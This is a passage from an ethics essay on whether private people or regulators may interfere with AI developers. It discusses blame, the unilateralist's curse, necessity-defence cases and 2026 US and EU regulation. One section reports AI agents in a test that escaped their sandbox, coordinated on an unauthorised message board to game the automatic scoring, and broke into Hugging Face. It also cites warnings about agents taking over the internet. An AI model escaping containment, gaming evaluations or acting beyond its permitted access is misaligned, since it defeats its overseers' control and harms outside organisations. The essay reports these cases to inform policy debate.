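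Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies joined Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. This supports the claim that they feel trapped. It also weakens any complaint they might make about interference, because a developer who says she would slow down if her competitors had to can hardly object when a regulator makes all of them slow down.

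So the race lessens the blame for moving fast, especially for companies that have tried to arrange a slowdown. It doesn't lessen the blame for lapses that would have taken little time to avoid, such as ignoring an alarm. It also doesn't affect thin responsibility, because nobody forces a company to build the most advanced models.

### Taking part to make AI safer

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the best case for taking part in AI development. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI, so he rejects comparing it to a throw of dice with fixed odds. A careful company can publish safety methods for others to use, and its good practices can attract talented people, which pushes competitors to adopt the same practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down.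 He reports that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. He also thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible.

Amodei's standard is whether his company makes the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. That standard is reasonable but hard to meet. On the invented figures above, the careful company would have to reduce its rival's risk from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent just to offset the risk it adds itself. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on others but also accelerates the field, which leaves everyone less time to make AI safe. Nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without Anthropic, and the people judging this have a great deal of money at stake. They may be entirely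 sincere, but there is still good reason to let outsiders check their judgment.

If Amodei is right, Anthropic's leaders are blameless. They may not be liable on McMahan's view either, because the facts would justify their actions, as with his pilot who bombs a military factory. If the leaders are wrong but their belief is reasonable, they are blameless but liable on McMahan's view. If their belief is wishful thinking, they are negligent. Most people would call negligence culpable, but Ferzan's view could protect an executive who sincerely believes a bad argument.

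The defence also covers only the risks that taking part requires, just as an ambulance driver's good reason for being on the road doesn't justify texting at the wheel.

### Thousands of contributors

Researchers, managers, investors and chip suppliers help to produce a frontier model. An engineer can often truthfully say that the model would have come out on the same day without her. But the staff of an AI company, unlike Bazargan's factory owners by the river, know about one another and work on a common plan. In this they are more like his twenty murderers, although they are trying to make a useful product rather than to kill anyone.

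Most AI developers don't decide how much risk to take, which lessens their blame but not that of the people who do decide. An engineer who knows what she is working on is still responsible in the thin sense, and she can leave. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Being able to leave doesn't mean that everyone who stays is to blame, since someone who works on safety might do more good inside a company than outside it.

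The authorities can interfere in many ways without working out how much blame each person bears. An order to stop training a model applies to the company, and an engineer whose project ends still has her freedom and probably her salary. If the authorities wanted to imprison people, it would matter very much who had decided what.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents escaped a testing environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour.

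*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 joined the attack. The reason they most often gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. The investigators rarely saw agents that seemed to want to deceive people. OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards during training since May.

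California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

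OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said that since the attack it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

The state still has to prove these allegations. METR's investigation doesn't settle them, because METR didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Even if the allegations are true, it would matter what people at the company had noticed. Someone who saw the signs and let the tests continue for no good reason was reckless, while someone who should have seen them but didn't was negligent and so would keep their protection on Ferzan's view.

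OpenAI's reply is a fair answer to the charge that it was unusually careless, but a weaker one to the charge that the attack was foreseeable. If other companies had already had similar problems, OpenAI had more reason to expect one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that agents at Anthropic had also escaped from test environments to cheat, and that METR had recorded dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

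OpenAI could be to blame for the break-in without being to blame for putting humanity at risk. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that more capable agents with the same tendencies could cause a catastrophe. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over much of the internet, and that the possible damage would keep growing after that.

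### What developers can no longer say

Mary Mallon had test results that supported her doubts, whereas AI companies get their warnings largely from their own tests. Amodei thinks every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. A developer who now runs similar agents in a similar environment can't say she had no reason to expect an escape.

The companies' own employees have warned them too. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. The models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new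 models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

The sources are anonymous, and employees can be wrong about how dangerous a model is. A careful developer would also hold back a model. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model. But it acknowledged that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Häggström would agree, since he thinks a dangerous model can do harm while the company is still testing it.

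A warning obliges developers to do only as much as the evidence supports. The break-in is a strong reason to isolate tests properly, watch agents more closely and stop when they escape, but it doesn't prove that the next model will kill anyone. A company that responds well to such warnings can remain blameless even if it keeps building AI, while one that carries on as before becomes more culpable with each incident.

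### What practice AI development belongs to

AI development meets some of the conditions that Quong thinks make careful driving a permissible practice. Any catastrophe would be incidental, since nobody needs one in order to benefit from AI. The risk of extinction falls on everybody, and many of the benefits, such as new medicines, would also reach everybody.

The comparison fails in other ways. Careful drivers are already doing what they can to avoid killing anyone, but developers could still reduce their risk by slowing down. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, if companies used it to work on safety, could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. And Quong's tax to compensate victims would be useless after human extinction.

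As with the chemical plant, whether building AI passes Quong's test depends largely on how one describes the practice. Building AI only as fast as one can learn to control it would probably pass, but building systems that even their makers can't control, to keep up with competitors, would probably fail. Amodei describes Anthropic's work in roughly the first way, while some of Mills's sources describe their industry in roughly the second. Quong's critics could add that each model's own benefits must justify its risk, so the medicines that one model helps to discover wouldn't justify the risk from another that mainly writes better advertisements.

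If the practice fails the test, people have a right not to have developers impose the risk on them. On Quong's view, a developer who acts as if people had no such right can be liable, even if she is blameless because her evidence was misleading.

### What each view implies

AI developers can be culpable, merely responsible, or neither. An executive is culpable if she believes there is a serious risk of catastrophe and could reduce it, but goes ahead for the sake of market share. A well-informed sceptic about the risk is merely responsible, as is someone who reasonably but wrongly thinks that taking part makes AI safer. A programmer is neither culpable nor responsible if she installs a routine update that, through an unforeseeable series of accidents, sets a dangerous system loose.

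Few company leaders can defend themselves as sceptics, since they know about the risk. Their best defence would be to show that taking part in AI development reduces the danger. Some of them may sincerely believe this, but none has yet shown it.

The table assumes that the developer's work would in fact cause a catastrophe, and that the interference is necessary and proportionate.

| View | Culpable developer | Merely responsible developer | Developer who is neither |
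|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who treat others wrongly lose their protection | Liable, except that Ferzan excludes negligence | Not liable for Ferzan; liable for Quong if she acts as if others had no right against the risk | Not liable |
| Choosing to run a risk is enough | Liable | Liable, but for Bazargan only up to her share of responsibility | Not liable |
| Posing a threat is enough | Liable | Liable | Liable |
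| Risky acts may be forbidden if those stopped are compensated | The community may ban the work, and owes her payment only if the ban puts her at a disadvantage | The same | The same |
| The size of the danger can justify interference | Permissible, and easier to justify because she has lost some of her rights | Permissible if it averts far more harm than it does | Permissible if it averts far more harm than it does |

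## Whether private persons may act on their own

Even if a developer is liable to interference, it doesn't follow that just anyone may interfere. A thief may deserve prison, but that doesn't entitle his neighbour to lock him in her cellar. This is easy to miss in the standard example, because the pedestrian has seconds to live and no time to call the police. People who fear AI can turn to courts and legislatures, and they usually have time to do so.

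### Judging one's own case

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke imagined people living without a government, each with a right to enforce morality against everyone else. He thought people judging their own disputes would favour themselves and their friends, and would punish others too harshly out of anger. He concluded that they should hand this power to a common authority with known laws and impartial judges. Locke made an exception for emergencies. A traveller may kill a robber who attacks him on the road, because the law can't protect him in time.

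This argument counts against both sides of the dispute about AI. A man who believes that a company will kill his children can't judge it impartially, but neither can executives whose fortunes depend on its next model.

Immanuel Kant's argument for public authority applies even to an activist who wants nothing for herself, because it doesn't assume that people are selfish. As the philosopher Arthur Ripstein explains it in *Force and Freedom* (2009), people are free when nobody else is their master. Even people of good will disagree about what rights they have and who is violating them. If one of them enforces her own opinion, even a correct one, the others have to live by her judgement, although she has no more authority over them than they have over her. Only public institutions that act for everyone under general rules can settle these disagreements between equals.

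The activist could reply that the developer already imposes a private judgement on eight billion people by deciding how much risk they should run. That is a good complaint, but it supports giving the decision to a public body, not to a second private person.

Nozick's protection agency could also forbid private force as an unreliable method of justice, because one person decides to harm a stranger without a hearing or anyone else checking the evidence.

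### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful and unselfish people will act too often if each may act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose ten people could each sabotage a harmless project, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to do it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65 percent. For *N* people who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

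| Each person's chance of wrongly acting | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. If they all read the same alarming articles, it is less likely that anyone acts wrongly, but more likely that several people do at once.

When any member of a group can act alone, the person with the most extreme opinion decides for everybody, even if the group's average opinion is accurate. In 1859, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. A landowner named Thomas Austin did so, expecting little harm, and the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland. Similarly, if several AI companies could build a dangerous model, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead.

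Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies, one of which is for people to share their evidence and arguments before anyone acts. However, they may not know who else is in the same position, and they may still disagree after talking.

They can also adjust their own estimates, as careful bidders do at an auction. The winner is often whoever overestimated the prize the most, so a sensible bidder offers less than she thinks it is worth. Someone considering acting alone should likewise ask how far she would trust her estimate if everyone else in her position had decided against acting. In one example, where estimates are typically wrong by about one unit, a person who is the only one able to act should do so if she estimates the benefit at above zero. If two people could act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* emphasises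 that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. But few people can make this correction reliably, especially when they are frightened.

The remaining remedy is to defer to others about what to do while keeping one's own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". People can defer to existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

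Deference has its own problems, since institutions can be biased and national laws leave each country free to act alone. But it is clearly the best of the three options for a private person considering force, because her mistake could kill someone and institutions she can defer to already exist.

### Why private violence would not work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, thinks that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, yet he argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that only lawful force could prevent this.

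Yudkowsky thinks lawful force differs from private violence because, in a well-run state, people can predict it and avoid it. Someone who pays his taxes knows that the police won't come for him. If any stranger might turn violent for reasons of his own, nobody could know how to stay safe. Yudkowsky wants a treaty, backed by state force if necessary, that puts the chips used for advanced AI under international supervision. He hopes that Altman and everyone else will obey it and have no other violence to fear.

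Yudkowsky also argues that private violence couldn't prevent the disaster. If one executive or researcher stopped work, somebody else would take over, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. A data centre in another country could be just as deadly as one nearby. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would only delay the disaster slightly, not save 5 percent of humanity. He compares turning to violence with killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however certain the parent was of the diagnosis.

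In April 2026 an attacker targeted Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The authorities blame hatred of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*). The campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay thought he was too dismissive of local efforts, because even a few months' delay could give governments time to pass laws. One reply was that peaceful local campaigns can help build a coalition for such laws, whereas violence makes this harder. Yudkowsky says that nonviolent movements succeed more often. A commenter who had reviewed the research was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 percent confident that peaceful ones do. Another objected that researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence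 that violence works. Because this evidence is disputed, it matters that the case against private violence doesn't depend on it alone.

### Liable developers and innocent bystanders

Even the views that count some developers as liable don't permit private attacks on them. The necessity condition rules out violence while milder means could work, and people can still vote, campaign and sue.

Defensive force also needs some *prospect of success*, meaning a reasonable chance of averting the threat. Philosophers disagree about whether this applies to a lone victim, since a woman who can't beat her attacker may surely still hit him. But she isn't claiming to protect others and puts no bystander at risk. An attack on a developer would leave the company, its computers and its competitors in place. Ferzan requires the defender to know that the injury will prevent a violation of rights, and no attacker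 could know that. Thomson's argument applies only if killing someone would prevent the death he is about to cause. On McMahan's account too, people are liable only to harm that averts a threat, so harming even a reckless executive wrongs them if it averts nothing.

Violence at a home or an office also endangers bystanders such as relatives, neighbours, cleaners and guards. An attacker can't easily tell which employees are responsible for the risk of catastrophe, and might hurt someone whose work was reducing it.

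Applying the lesser-evil view means counting the ways an attack could raise the risk of extinction as well as the ways it could lower it. With eight billion lives at stake, an attack that lowered the risk by just one in a billion would save eight lives on average, which may seem to justify it. But an attack could also put a less careful person in charge, make companies more secretive, or turn the public against laws that would make AI safer. Each of these effects is far more likely than one in a billion. If the attack makes a catastrophe more likely overall, the number of lives at stake strengthens the case against it.

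### If governments fail to act

One commenter asked Yudkowsky what people should do if the government refuses to act, given how much technology companies can spend to influence politicians. Locke allowed the traveller to defend himself because the law couldn't protect him in time. A government that ignores a danger may seem to leave people just as unprotected.

A legislature that hears the evidence and decides not to act has made a decision, even if a bad one. If losing a political argument entitled people to use force, their opponents could use it too when they lost. Someone who believed that AI would soon cure cancer would be entitled to attack the officials who were slowing it down. A government's failure to act also doesn't make private violence more likely to work.

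Another commenter pointed out that lawful authority and the state are not always the same, as when the English Parliament fought Charles I. This is a fair objection to treating whatever a government does as legitimate. A commenter from Russia added that everyone there breaks some laws, so obeying the law doesn't keep people safe from the state. Yudkowsky's argument about predictable force therefore works best where the rule of law is real. But Parliament claimed to represent the country, unlike a few people acting on their own estimate of a danger. Locke also thought that a people may resist a government that betrays its trust, but he left that judgement to the people as a whole and expected a few malcontents to achieve nothing if the rest didn't share their grievance.

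None of this removes the ordinary right to act in an emergency. If a laboratory technician sees a colleague about to open a flask that she knows contains a deadly virus, she may grab his arm. She has no time to call anyone, she can see that it will work, and she hardly hurts him.

### Pleading necessity in court

American law has a similar exception, the *necessity defence*, which allows people to break a law to prevent a greater harm. Opponents of nuclear power tried to use it in the 1970s, after a mass occupation of the construction site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire.

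In *State v. Dorsey* (1978), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire upheld the trespass conviction of one of the protesters. The court held that the necessity defence didn't cover dangers that were debatable or not imminent. Earlier cases had involved simple dangers that any juror could recognise, such as mink threatening a farmer's geese. The court added that Congress and the state legislature had already chosen to support nuclear power, and that jurors shouldn't remake national policy in a technical field through individual trials. The protesters could also still use lawful means, and the court said that the failure of those means so far did "not make a case of necessity".

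In *State v. Warshow*, a similar case from Vermont, the court required the harm to be reasonably certain to occur, but the defendants had claimed only to be preventing a possible accident. The courts were deciding who should judge whether nuclear power was safe, not whether it was safe. Locke and Kant were also concerned with who should decide.

Some of this reasoning applies less well to AI. If lawmakers have never decided whether a particular kind of system is safe enough to build, a court can't say that protesters are trying to overturn their decision. Requiring the danger to be imminent also works badly if nobody can stop the disaster by then. But these are better arguments for earlier public regulation than for letting each defendant decide when the danger is great enough.

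California courts have been strict too. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* (Simpson, 2026) describes an April 2026 ruling against an activist who had entered poultry farms. He and his colleagues had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained volunteers well in advance, which undermined his claim that he was responding to an emergency. But the court said he should have been allowed to argue, against two of the charges, that he honestly believed necessity made his actions lawful.

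Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher and an organiser for Stop AI, was tried by a jury in California after a protest at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025. The protesters chained the front door shut and sat in front of it. According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), the police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that Kaufmyn planned to plead necessity and hoped to call Altman as a witness.

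The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified as an expert at the Stop AI protester's trial, but the jury found her guilty of all four charges. The judge then dismissed one of them. *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (Gazetteer SF, 2026) reports that she was sentenced to 14 days and had to serve seven. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark's complaint that a 69-year-old went to jail for nonviolent protest while AI executives who warn of extinction did not.

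A blockade like Kaufmyn's is much easier to defend morally than violence. She acted openly, accepted the punishment and was trying to persuade the public rather than settle the matter herself. The police could undo the blockade by cutting a chain. But it still unlawfully interfered with other people's work, and she could have lawfully delivered the same message from the pavement.

### What people may lawfully do

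A private person can sue and leave the decision to a judge. Nagle (2026) reports in *Just the Docs* that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a fifth company in November 2026 to freeze the development of the most advanced AI. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* describes lawyers' doubts about whether anyone can sue to stop such a disaster before it happens. The appeal court in the Large Hadron Collider case dismissed Wagner's fear as speculative. People who sue AI companies have better evidence of danger than Wagner had, including the Hugging Face break-in and the executives' own warnings, but they still have to persuade a court that it has the power to act.

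Suing is usually easier after something has gone wrong. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond 2026) reports that people who were present at a school shooting in Canada filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and Altman. Such cases can make companies more careful, but they come too late for a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Private plaintiffs can also have interests of their own. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI business, asked a court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he lost because he had sued too late. Locke would have approved of the case being decided by a court rather than by a rival.

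Protest and voting can work more quickly. Pause AI holds lawful demonstrations and meets members of Congress. Its American leader, Holly Elmore, told Goldman that she had expelled the founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law. In April 2026 voters in a town near St. Louis voted out every council member up for re-election after the council approved a data centre, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Local votes can't stop AI elsewhere, but arguments can spread. Yudkowsky told supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centres that the ban wouldn't protect anyone from a data centre abroad. The supporters later added limits on chip exports to their proposal, and he thinks his comment may have helped.

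Employees need no special justification to refuse to work on a dangerous project, because a company has no right to make people keep working for it, and someone who leaves decides only what she will do herself. For the same reason, one resignation may achieve little if the company can replace her, as Yudkowsky thinks it usually can. A refusal by many skilled people at once would be harder for the company to ignore.

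Disclosure is more complicated because one person can release information that nobody can take back. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. His case looks like a counterexample to the advice to defer. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the leaks that turned out well and forget the others, and that the public might have voted for this one. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more broadly.

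An employee who reveals that a model failed a safety test helps others judge the danger, but one who publishes the model itself may create a new danger that nobody can undo. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures but not others, so an employee has reason to get legal advice first. If she can report the failed test to a regulator, officials can check her report and demand the company's records without making anything dangerous public.

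## What regulators may do to AI developers

An official who learns of a failed safety test can demand records, send inspectors or delay a release. She needs far less justification for this than a private person would need for violence. Drug regulation illustrates why. In most countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. A refusal can cost the company a lot of money, but it doesn't injure anyone there. The company knew the rules before it started the research, and it can submit better evidence or appeal. A mistaken refusal can usually be corrected, unlike the killing of a careful driver.

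A regulator doesn't have to decide whether anyone is to blame. A police officer may stop a driver for doing 60 in a 30 zone without showing that the driver would have hit anybody. Similarly, a regulator can require outside testing of every powerful model, whether the company that built it is careful or careless. Courts can settle whether AI developers are culpable when they have to decide who should pay for a particular harm.

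If a developer has no right to release a dangerous model, a regulator who forbids the release does not infringe any right. American law makes this less certain when a developer wants to publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

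Most of these advantages depend on how a government regulates. A secret order that takes effect at once and allows no appeal is still milder than violence, but it gives a company no time to prepare and little chance to correct a mistake.

### Whether states have to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states are not merely permitted to regulate AI but obliged to. Human rights law binds governments rather than companies, so their argument concerns a government's duty to protect people from what companies do:

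1. Under the right to life, states must protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private businesses and natural disasters.
2. A threat can trigger this duty even if it is neither certain nor imminent.
3. Under the *precautionary principle*, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm.
4. Many experts think AI might cause human extinction, although others disagree.
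5. So states must regulate AI.

The argument is weakest where it extends the precautionary principle to AI. The principle's best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns the environment. Druzin and colleagues point out that states also apply it to food safety and public health, and that environmental law began partly to protect human life. But they acknowledge that its reach is disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as a general principle of law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil rights, has explicitly endorsed precaution to protect the right to life, but in the context of environmental damage and climate change.

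The court cases are also less helpful than they first appear. The European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must protect people from dangerous activities such as running a rubbish tip near houses. In that case, experts had warned of a methane explosion at a tip in Istanbul two years before one killed 39 people. The danger of methane exploding was undisputed, but experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all.

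Druzin and colleagues also rely on a complaint by Torres Strait islanders against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats expected from rising seas in 10 to 15 years. The committee found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. A government could make the same argument about AI, but only by claiming that it will still have time to act later, which people worried about fast AI progress deny.

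Even if the duty exists, it leaves governments a lot of choice. The European court has said that regulation of a dangerous activity must cover its licensing, operation and supervision, but it lets states choose appropriate means. One government might require a licence for every large model, while another might require only tests and incident reports. The United States ratified the civil rights treaty on the understanding that US courts can't enforce it directly, so the argument is unlikely to force Congress to act.

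In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a country may base its health policy on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. By similar reasoning, a government may legitimately regulate AI developers based on the warnings of serious AI researchers, even if most of their colleagues are less worried.

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that governments should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks are speculative. This is a reasonable objection to a long ban but a poor one to mandatory testing, which is one of the ways governments find out more. The law professor Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He thinks regulators can act on less evidence than usual in these cases,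 as long as they choose the least costly measures that work.

Druzin and colleagues would keep AI products off the market until their makers fully understand the possible harm. They concede that shifting the burden of proof this way lacks enough international support. It would also amount to a ban on large models, since nobody fully understands any of them.

### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

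In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the order told agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers could ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". They could then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days. The order said that nothing in this part authorised mandatory licensing.

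Critics disagreed about what was wrong with it. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it laid the groundwork for sensible regulation but should have been mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that it was already an involuntary licensing system in practice. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* objected that it relied on broad presidential discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking, in which agencies publish proposed rules and answer comments.

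Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company said that it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing its national security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The department never explained the controls, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

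Meanwhile, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that this shouldn't become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the episode as evidence that the government had not merely been singling out Anthropic.

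| | Executive order | Controls on Anthropic | Limited release of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Cybersecurity | National security, without details | The government's request |
| Public evidence of danger | Anthropic's description of Mythos | None from the government for this decision | None from the government for this decision |
| Cost to the company | Up to 30 days of early access, if it agrees | Two models off the market for 19 days | A delay of about two weeks for most customers |
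| Way to appeal | Hardly needed if the scheme is truly voluntary | No public procedure | No formal order to appeal against |

### Judging the American measures

A government may have good reason to keep some evidence secret, since publishing a way to make a model hack a bank would help criminals. But it could show the evidence to the company, a judge with security clearance or a congressional committee. It could also tell the public what kind of danger it feared, since nobody can judge whether an order was necessary if the only reason given is "national security".

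The controls on Anthropic were also badly suited to stopping hackers. As written, they would have let an American criminal keep using the models while barring a foreign engineer who worked on their safety. A limited release to vetted customers, like OpenAI's two weeks later, would have addressed the danger more directly.

Some invented figures show why this matters even if the danger was real. Suppose the withdrawal cost Anthropic and its customers $1 billion and reduced the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by one percentage point. The expected benefit was also $1 billion, so the order roughly broke even. But suppose a limited release would have cost $200 million and achieved nine-tenths of that reduction, for an expected benefit of $900 million. Full withdrawal would then cost an extra $800 million for only $100 million in extra benefit. So an order can look proportionate compared with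 doing nothing and still be unnecessary, because a milder measure would have done nearly as well.

The officials may have known something that would change these figures. If they had learned on June 12 that criminals were about to use Fable for an attack, they could reasonably have acted first and looked for a milder measure afterwards. A withdrawal of less than three weeks is a fairly small loss if it prevents a serious attack. But this defence requires evidence, and the department has not published any.

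There were also reasons to suspect the government's motives. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and wanted to label it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't very frightened of the model and were punishing a company they disliked. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is more cautious, granting that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. The later restriction on OpenAI makes it less likely that officials were only retaliating against Anthropic, but dislike may still have affected how harshly they treated each company.

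A right of appeal would help with both mistakes and grudges. American export law exempts such decisions from the kind of court review that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, although companies can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. The restriction on GPT-5.6 was even harder to challenge because OpenAI had formally agreed to it. OpenAI had an obvious reason to agree, having just seen what happened to Anthropic.

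The administration completed its framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, on the Lawfare website, that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could see it or whether companies could share models with foreign governments. Conner's Center for American Progress article describes how officials could abuse such secrecy, for example by giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats.

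Companies can't easily obey secret rules, just as drivers couldn't easily obey a secret speed limit. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their hacking tests classified but publish a threshold, based on computing power or a model's abilities, that tells developers when to expect a review. This would keep most of the security benefit of secret tests and still give companies fair notice.

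The voluntary order was easy to justify, at least as written. Asking OpenAI to begin with a limited release was a mild measure, but the procedure was poor. The controls on Anthropic might have been justified as an emergency measure, but the government hasn't shown that they were necessary. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) presents the withdrawal as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system.

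### Rules that companies know in advance

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

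A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and can challenge a fine in court. Druzin and colleagues complain that the Act doesn't directly address human extinction, which is true of its main duties. But companies can show they comply by following a code of practice that requires them to consider loss of control over a model.

California's law is milder. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. A year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn about such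 risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let officials stop a release.

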